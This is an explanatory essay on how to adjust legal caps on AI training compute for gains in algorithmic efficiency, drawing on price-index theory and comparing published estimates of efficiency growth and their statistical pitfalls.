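# Index-number problems in measuring effective compute for caps on AI training

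## Compute caps, effective compute and price indices

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Several draft treaties on advanced AI rely on such a cap. A fixed cap becomes less strict over time, because researchers keep finding training methods that produce a more capable model from the same computation. A regulator who wants the cap to stay as strict as it was at first has to lower it, and so needs a measure of how far to lower it. Statistical offices have worked for about a century on a similar measure, the consumer price index, and much of the trouble they have had with it also arises in adjusting a compute cap.

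### What a cap limits

A developer trains a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total differs from the speed of the chips, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

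Policymakers like training compute as a measure mostly because it is convenient. Heim (2024) argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that a developer can calculate it before training starts, and that outsiders may be able to check it without learning trade secrets. A developer also gains little by using less compute to stay under a limit, since a smaller run with the same methods generally yields a weaker model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

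Existing laws mostly use training compute to trigger extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A cap goes further and forbids training above a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that give numbers would set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists older suggestions, the lowest being 10^21 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Miotti and Wasil. The published figures differ by a factor of a million before any adjustment for better algorithms.

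Heim's point about smaller runs holds only while methods stay the same, but researchers keep improving them. They redesign the network, clean up the training data or refine the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and any of these can cut the operations needed for a given result. If a new method halves them, a developer exactly at the cap can put the saved half into a larger model or more data, producing a system that would have required twice the permitted compute with the old methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

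Faster or cheaper chips have no such effect, because they lower the cost of an operation and leave the number of operations unchanged. Article 51(3) of the AI Act nevertheless has the European Commission amend the threshold where necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim considers the mention of hardware somewhat misplaced.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past algorithmic innovations and counts how many could still have been developed under compute caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the algorithmic progress that erodes them.

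### Effective compute and the example cap

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A(t) denotes that gain after t years, with A(0) = 1. If the methods of year t need a fifth of the compute that base-year methods needed for the same result, then A(t) = 5, and a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 5×10^24 FLOP, the amount a developer using base-year methods would need to match it.

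Holding a cap steady means holding effective compute at the level of the original cap, T(0). A run of C operations then complies if C × A(t) is no greater than T(0). Dividing by A(t) gives the recalibrated cap:

T(t) = T(0) / A(t)

The example used throughout is a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP, with efficiency tripling each year. After three years A = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the recalibrated cap is about 3.7×10^23 FLOP.

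| Years since the base year | Efficiency index A | Recalibrated cap (FLOP) | Effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1×10^24 | 9×10^25 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7×10^23 | 2.7×10^26 |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. A developer could legally repeat that run in the first year after the base year but not in the second. The last column shows that if the regulator leaves the cap at 10^25 FLOP, developers in year three can build what would have taken 27 times the cap in the base year.

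The cap depends heavily on A. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year, and the table uses the lowest. At tenfold a year, the example cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP in three years, 37 times lower than in the table.

Lowering the cap also stops helping below a certain level. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored (the H100 is a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025). They estimate that such a cluster can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that rate, it would take about 37 weeks to reach the example cap for year three. If the cap kept falling at the same pace, it would be 1.4×10^22 FLOP after six years, which the cluster could reach in about ten days. *The Closing Window* argues more generally that compute-based governance probably becomes infeasible at some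 stage if efficiency keeps rising, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model.

### Proposals for caps that fall

At least one detailed proposal already contains a way to lower its cap. It comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They set the limit slightly below the compute of leading models at the time, partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress, and expect models at the limit to become more capable each year.

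Article IV lets a technical body modify the thresholds. Under Article III, its director may change them immediately if inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The technical body could evaluate models from the monitored runs to see how much a medium-sized run now achieves, and adjust the thresholds accordingly.

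These two articles specify who may change the threshold but not by how much. This matters because when two governments with vetoes fail to agree on a cut, the old number stands and the cap effectively loosens. With an agreed index, the threshold would fall by default, and a government that wanted a looser cap would have to argue for it. However, any error in the index would also pass into the cap by default.

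The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and allow only approved techniques in monitored runs. If those restrictions worked, A would grow slowly and the cap would need little adjustment. An efficiency index would then also serve as a check on whether the research restrictions were working.

A regulator who wants to monitor the leading developers needs a threshold that rises as they use more compute, while one who wants to keep all developers below a certain level of capability needs a threshold that falls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of the first kind, which triggers extra scrutiny at 10^26 FLOP and is meant to rise over time so that it catches only a handful of leading systems.

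### Anthropic's "4x effective compute" trigger

AI companies have already used effective compute in their own rules to decide when to run safety tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. The policy defined effective compute as "roughly the amount of compute it would have taken to train ..." without any improvements in technique. It proposed tracking this with measures such as cross-entropy loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

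The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the fourfold trigger but changed the definition of effective compute. Effective compute now grew by a factor of K when a model improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted combination of datasets, such as coding and science, and called the measurement an open research question. It had no sufficiently precise metric for fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run, so it treated six months' worth of them as a separate trigger.

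Outsiders could not work out how the company calculated its figures. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Thomas Larsen objected that the 2023 definition specifies a metric but not the baseline techniques or the model size at which the comparison applies. It also has no rule for techniques that raise task performance without lowering loss. He added that OpenAI used a twofold increase in effective compute as a trigger without defining the term. Larsen suggested dropping the concept and tying the tests to gains on a named benchmark.

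The gap had practical consequences. In 2024 Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* presented a model that outperformed Claude 3 Opus, until then the company's most capable. The new model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding evaluation, against 38% for Opus. Anthropic nevertheless stated that it had not reached the fourfold threshold. That may well have been right, but readers could not check it or agree on what the company was counting. Effective compute could mean physical compute times an efficiency factor, or the amount of compute that would predict the model's performance. These definitions give different results for a small model trained on far more data than is efficient, because the extra operations count in full under the first and for much less under the second.

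Anthropic still applied the trigger in its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, but dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions the trigger only in its changelog. A footnote in that version multiplies a threefold increase in compute by a threefold gain in efficiency to get a ninefold "effective scaleup", but gives no method for measuring either. A loose measure is adequate for a company that schedules its own tests, but a legal cap needs one that rival developers and governments would all calculate the same way.

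### How a price index works

A consumer price index measures how much a household's shopping costs now relative to a base period. To build one, a statistical office draws up a basket, a fixed list of goods with quantities, and prices it each period. Suppose a household buys 100 kilos of bread at 2 euros a kilo and 300 kilos of potatoes at 1 euro a kilo in the base year, spending 500 euros. If bread later costs 3 euros a kilo and potatoes 1.10, the same basket costs 630 euros and the index is 630/500, or 1.26.

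Weighting each price rise by the item's share of the budget gives the same figure. Bread took 40% of the budget and its price rose by 50%, while potatoes took 60% and their price rose by 10%, so the weighted average rise is 26%. If the two shares were swapped, the same price rises would average 34%.

But the household has no attachment to that exact basket. When bread gets expensive it can eat more potatoes, and may be no worse off for it. In 1924 the Soviet economist Alexander Konüs built this into a definition of the "true" cost of living, which compares the least spending that keeps a person equally well off at two sets of prices. If e(p, u) is the smallest outlay that secures a standard of living u at prices p, the cost-of-living index is

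e(new prices, u) / e(old prices, u)

Suppose the household could eat just as well for 600 euros by buying less bread and more potatoes. Its cost of living has then risen by 20%, though the fixed basket costs 26% more. Statistical offices cannot observe u, so in practice they use baskets instead.

### From prices to compute

The same construction fits a compute cap closely. Let c(q, t) be the least training compute with which the methods of year t can reach a capability q, and let q₀ be the capability that the cap allowed in its first year, so that c(q₀, 0) = T(0). The efficiency index is

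A(t) = c(q₀, 0) / c(q₀, t)

Substituting this into the formula for the recalibrated cap gives T(t) = c(q₀, t), the least compute now needed to reach the capability that the cap originally allowed. A is the reciprocal of Konüs's ratio, because A rises as the compute required, which plays the role of price, falls. Just as a government raises an indexed pension so that a pensioner can still afford the same standard of living, it would lower an indexed cap so that developers could still reach the same capability but no more.

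| Consumer price index | Efficiency index for a compute cap |
|---|---|
| Price of a good | Training compute needed for a result |
| Basket of goods | Set of test results |
| Base period | Year in which the cap took effect |
| Fixed standard of living | Capability that the cap first allowed |
| Weights from household spending | Weights that someone has to choose |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. Household spending shows what matters to households, and a statistician can take the shares from a budget survey. A training run produces coding ability, chemistry knowledge and everything else the model can do together, and no record divides the compute among them. Even if one did, the shares would be the wrong weights for a safety cap, because a skill that takes up little of the training may be the one the regulator fears most. The weights therefore have to come from a judgement about how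 dangerous each skill is.

The comparison in the first row is also imperfect. Shops post their prices, but c(q, t) is the least compute that would have sufficed, and developers disclose at most the compute they used. Researchers have to infer c(q, t) from those disclosures or train models themselves to find it.

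## Measuring how fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers have tried three ways of measuring gains in training efficiency. They retrain models until they match an old result, fit statistical models to large collections of published systems, or remove single innovations from a modern training method to see how much more compute it then needs. Their estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

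### Retraining to match an old result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations needed to train newer networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in its test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained the newer networks mainly from open-source code. GoogLeNet (2014) matched AlexNet's accuracy with 4.3 times less compute, and EfficientNet-b0 (2019) with 44 times less. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year.

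The method needs only an old score and working code for newer models. It gives A for that score with no assumption about how compute relates to performance. OpenAI, which published the study, compared the result to adjusting dollars for inflation.

The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the data, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. The gain also varies by task. In English-to-French translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

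The measured rate of efficiency gain also depends on the score chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the compute required to reach different levels of ImageNet accuracy halved. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.67 months at 88%, which was close to the best results of the time. If sustained for a year, the last rate would mean a gain of about 250,000-fold. When models have only just reached a score, the record to fit is very short. The method is therefore least stable for the kind of score that a compute cap set near the frontier would use as its base-year result.

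Retraining at that level also takes a lot of compute. Even if efficiency triples every year, each attempt to match the example cap's base-year result would take 3.7×10^23 FLOP in year three. Recent studies have therefore used small models. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model the size of GPT-2 Small to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach compared the records with GPT-2's original training in 2019 and found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant, and about 2.2-fold after a rough allowance for better data. Some of the winning techniques probably work only at that size, and the entrants optimise for a single target.

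### Regression on published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, trained nothing to a fixed target. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's publication date, number of parameters N, amount of training data D and loss on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and its data:

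L = E + G/N^α + H/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and G, H, α and β are constants. To account for progress, the model replaces N with N·e^(gY) and D with D·e^(hY), where Y is years since a reference date, so that each parameter and each piece of data counts for more every year. Training takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months by this estimate, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

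The paper is best known for a much larger number, a total gain of about 22,000-fold, which comes from extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and pointed out that they don't observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

In a regression like this, efficiency is whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labour or capital. Efficiency therefore includes the effect of anything the researchers leave out, such as better data, and would include a drift towards test settings that produce higher scores. Developers also tended to introduce new methods and larger models together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The regression gives no reliable figure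 for short periods, so a regulator using it for an annual adjustment would be applying a long-run average to a single year.

### Selection bias

The regression also assumes that everyone training a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed why this matters. A developer learns from small experiments how good its methods are, then decides how much data and compute to use. The researcher sees how much data and compute the developer chose, but not how good the methods behind that choice were.

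If developers with weak methods compensate by training on more data, the largest runs perform poorly for their size, and the regression underestimates the effect of scale. Too much of the improvement in models is then attributed to time, so the estimate of progress is too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of the second, though Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously.

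The 2024 estimate may be too high. In controlled experiments, where selection cannot occur, the exponent β that describes the benefit of more data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so as a first pass Whitfill suggests that the regression overstates the rate about ninefold. Correcting for this means dividing the logarithm of the annual gain by nine. If the correction held in full for compute, a threefold annual gain would shrink to 1.13-fold, and the example cap would fall to 6.9×10^24 FLOP in three years instead of 3.7×10^23.

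That reading is extreme, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. But Anson Ho, joint first author of the regression, later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The same review reports that rerunning the regression on updated data left the central estimate at about threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

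Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with part of the selection bias by estimating a separate efficiency for each major developer. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of the data, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a mathematics benchmark the cut was 11-fold. But efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. If developers choose the size of each training run partly because of these differences, some selection bias remains.

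### From benchmark scores to an annual gain

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took another route to separating compute from methods. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each model. They then related that score to training compute F:

C = k·log F + b

Here k is the number of points a model gains when compute grows by a given proportion, and b is the quality of the methods. Compute and methods improved together, so estimating k and b from all models at once would again make their effects hard to separate. The researchers therefore first estimated k within families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only compute varies within a family, so k is the slope of the line relating score to the logarithm of compute.

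With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). For the first LLaMA family, k was 0.18 and Δb was 0.30, a gain of about fivefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. LLaMA 2 gave fourfold (1 to 10) and LLaMA 3.1 gave 20-fold (7 to 50). Averaging k over the families gave a central estimate of sixfold.

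The interval of 2 to 10 understates the uncertainty because it reflects the scatter of b over time but takes k as given, and Ho and colleagues name k as a large source of doubt. They had only four models from each family. They could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a low k, but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler procedure. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope implies a gain of 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, implies 60-fold, which is the top of the range that *The Closing Window* cites. The procedure measures the fall in compute needed to reach an existing capability, which is the right quantity for a cap. But a line through a handful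 of models can give a badly wrong estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

### Removing single innovations

A controlled experiment avoids selection bias because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reverted one component of a small modern language model at a time to an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all the tested changes together reduced it 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for three improvements they had not tested brought the total to about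 76-fold, which is smaller than the earlier regression's estimate of 22,000-fold by a factor of around 290.

They then looked for gains that appear only in larger runs. They trained models of several sizes using both transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extended both trends to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for 2023, and attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A better balance between model size and data added a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else a 2.6-fold gain. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold.

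This reconstruction omits post-training and any innovations that nobody thought to include. It also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold estimate they had set out to explain, so the experiments do not settle whether that estimate was too high.

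Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied whole training recipes instead of single components. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes on their own cut it by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year (one-standard-deviation range 1.49 to 1.65). They expect the true gain to be larger at the scale of leading models, and they did not test synthetic data.

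### Comparing the estimates

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it is a coincidence that several well-known estimates fall close to threefold a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running a finished model, which is weak evidence of the compute needed to train one. The most recent pooled estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, but its main input also measures the cost of running models.

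Among the estimates that concern training, controlled experiments give the lowest rates. They use small models and leave out post-training, so they probably understate the progress relevant to a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Observational estimates can be too high when developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, because the usual count omits the larger model's compute. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Epoch acknowledges that there is too little public data to measure the post-training part reliably.

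The table applies each rate to the example cap, assuming that it stays constant for three years.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year (interval) | Example cap after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retraining yearly recipes | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 2.6×10^24 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining to an old image score | 1.7 | 2.0×10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Removing innovations, then extrapolating | 2.1 (1.8–2.6) | 1.1×10^24 |
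| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Regression on loss | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 5.1×10^23 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on MMLU-Pro | 3.5 | 2.3×10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, LLaMA slope | 5 (2–10) | 8×10^22 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10 (2–50) | 10^22 |
| MIRI | Lines through the most efficient models | 16 to 60 | 2.4×10^21 to 4.6×10^19 |

### How a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the cap

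The rates in the LLaMA interval alone imply very different caps. If training efficiency doubles each year, the example cap falls to about 1.3×10^24 FLOP after three years. If efficiency grows fivefold a year, the cap falls to 8×10^22, and if it grows tenfold, to 10^22. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 5 in the annual rate, which becomes a factor of 125 in the cap. The 16-chip cluster that the MIRI draft agreement leaves unmonitored would need well over two years to reach the highest of these caps, but only about a week to reach the lowest.

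Errors in estimating the rate of efficiency growth compound. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, an initial cap of T(0) falls to T(0)/r^n after n years. A regulator who overestimates r by a factor m sets the cap too low by a factor of m^n. An overestimate of 20% makes the cap too low by a factor of 1.7 after three years and 6.2 after ten.

The benchmark method has a second exponential before this one, because the slope k is in the exponent of the annual gain. If Δb stays at 0.30 and k falls by a third, from 0.18 (the first LLaMA value) to 0.12 (the LLaMA 3.1 value, estimated from four models), the annual gain rises from 5.3-fold to 12.2-fold. The cap after three years then drops from 6.7×10^22 to 5.5×10^21 FLOP, which makes it twelve times stricter.

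This assumes that the regulator makes the same error every year. If each year's estimate were equally uncertain but the errors were independent, high and low errors would partly cancel, and the 125-fold range would narrow to about 16-fold. Errors can't cancel when the regulator applies one estimated rate every year, because a wrong value of k pushes every adjustment in the same direction. The regulator could avoid this problem by matching the base-year result again in year three, which would measure the whole gain at once, so any error would enter the cap only once. But that would require training runs close to the size of the cap.

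## Choosing the reference algorithm and base year

A regulator who reports that training has become ten times more efficient has to specify the reference method and the scale at which the two are compared. Some new methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, while others save little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. A cap based on gains measured on small models can therefore be set at the wrong level.

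### How the gain can depend on scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old one. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function f(C), where C is the training compute used with the old method. The new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). If f(10^21) = 10, the new method needs 10^20 FLOP to match the old one at 10^21 FLOP.

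The shape of f depends on how quickly each method improves with compute. The part of the loss above its irreducible floor usually shrinks roughly as a power of compute. Suppose this part is aC^(-α) for the old method and bC^(-β) for the new one. The two methods perform equally when

b(C/f)^(-β) = aC^(-α)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1-α/β)

If α equals β, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the new method's loss falls faster with scale, so its advantage grows. If β is smaller, the advantage shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

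Suppose α/β = 0.8, so that f grows as C^0.2, and researchers measure a gain of 10 at 10^21 FLOP. At the example cap of 10^25 FLOP, the gain is larger by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, which makes it about 63. A regulator who relied on the small experiment would lower the cap to 10^24 FLOP, but keeping performance at its original level requires a cap of 1.6×10^23 FLOP. With 10^24 FLOP and the new method, a developer could match an old-method run of 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would have loosened tenfold despite the adjustment.

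### LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with transformers is the best evidence that exponents can differ. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

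The fitted exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, a ratio of 0.72, so the gain grows as C^0.28, somewhat faster than in the illustration. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs at a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less at 2.5 above it. Extrapolating the trend to the compute of leading models in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, gives a gain of about 77-fold.

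Earlier studies gave the transformer's gain as a single number. Ho and colleagues (2024) used a regression to estimate it at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) put it at 20- to 50-fold, using the translation scores in the paper that introduced the transformer. These figures need not conflict if the gain grows with compute, because the studies looked at models of different sizes.

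### Gains that grow, shrink or do both

A more current example is the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, while a dense model uses all its parameters every time. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage over dense models grows as a power of compute. Their formula predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with seven times as many active parameters on the same trillion tokens (word fragments), and the final losses differed by only about 0.01.

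A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues found the opposite, that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models diminishes beyond a certain scale. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the study's fixed dataset, which probably left those models undertrained, since they do best with more data and fewer active parameters. The measured direction of f can therefore depend on how carefully researchers set up each method.

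Sanderson and colleagues looked for innovations that help only at large scale. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, with and without several changes. Two of the changes were less resource-intensive versions of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the words of a text to one another. Both wasted compute in the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 for multi-query attention and 0.52 for sparse attention. In the larger model, the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96, close to the break-even value of 1. The gains from two changes they had classed as independent of scale shrank, from 1.84 to 1.42 for layer normalisation and from 1.87 to 1.35 for rotary position encoding.

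Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with its losses. With either form of attention, the model reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline, which should have meant a gain of at least 1 by the researchers' definition.

The evidence that gains shrink as models grow is better for optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best cut the training needed by a factor of 1.4 in models of 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 in models of 1.2 billion. A regulator that applied the small-model figure to larger models would make the example cap too strict, lowering it to 7.1×10^24 FLOP instead of 9.1×10^24.

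A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data can also count as a new method. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla result was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would save by starting to follow it.

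By their formula, switching from the old rule to the new one saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.8 at 10^21 and a factor of about 46 at 10^25. But between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, the gain falls from a factor of about 1.5 to 1, so extrapolating from that range would suggest that the new rule was becoming useless. The 46-fold figure is hypothetical, since a developer following the old rule at 10^25 FLOP would train a model of some 6 trillion parameters on only 260 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues say they do not know which rule many developers followed.

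### Extrapolating from small models

Gundlach and colleagues' fits begin nine orders of magnitude below the example cap. Over that range, a gain that grows as C^0.28 rises by a factor of about 330. Changing the exponent gap by 25% in either direction, which moved their historical total so much, would put this factor anywhere from 77 to about 1,400.

Differences that look negligible in experiments can matter over a large range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of their transformer to older versions, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, and they describe the gain from these components as independent of scale. But if the difference is real, the gain would grow by a factor of about 2.4 between 10^16 and 10^25 FLOP.

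The statistical error in the exponents is small, at most 0.001. Tuning is a bigger worry because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs. With equally thorough tuning at every size, LSTMs might scale better than they did in the experiments.

A badly tuned reference algorithm also inflates the gain at any single scale. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used recipe for training a 100-million-parameter model doubled its training speed. Several papers had used that recipe as the baseline for their own optimisers. A regulator who did the same would halve the cap to offset a gain that came only from tuning the old method properly. The definition of the reference algorithm would therefore need to cover the data, the optimiser and the tuning procedure as well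 as the architecture.

The gain from one component also depends on the rest of the recipe. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time multiply to 21.7-fold, but adopting all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The example cap would allow 4.6×10^23 FLOP using the first figure and 1.3×10^24 FLOP using the second.

All these experiments concern pretraining. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also works better at scale. A small model may succeed too rarely to learn from its successes. But nobody has measured f(C) for this kind of training.

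### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues use a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, built with the same method but more compute each year, to show how much the reference algorithm can matter. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as scale increases, but their gain over dense transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress against that reference is zero.

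The second rate is zero because of the assumption that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient at every scale, which conflicts with the findings of Tian and colleagues. If the models' advantage grows with compute, the second rate would also be positive, but the two references would still give different rates except by coincidence.

For a cap, the right estimate of progress in this example is zero, because no method has improved and the compute needed to reach any given performance is the same every year. A regulator who mistook the 63% for progress would lower the example cap to 2.3×10^24 FLOP after three years, which would reduce the performance developers could reach under it.

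The disagreement disappears if the regulator holds performance fixed. Suppose LSTMs would need K operations to reach q₀, the performance that the cap first allowed. The gain over LSTMs at that performance is K/c(q₀, 0) in the base year and K/c(q₀, t) in year t. Dividing the second by the first gives c(q₀, 0)/c(q₀, t), which is A(t) as defined earlier. K cancels, so any reference algorithm that can reach q₀ gives the same index.

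Estimates based on each year's most capable models do not hold performance fixed, so some of the progress they record may come from growing compute. Forethought cites projections by Gundlach and colleagues of a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 (about 3.5-fold a year) if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold (about 1.9-fold a year) if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. After three years, the example cap would be 2.4×10^23 FLOP at the first rate and 1.5×10^24 FLOP at the second. Neither rate suits the example cap, because the first includes the effect of growing compute and the second describes runs ten million times smaller.

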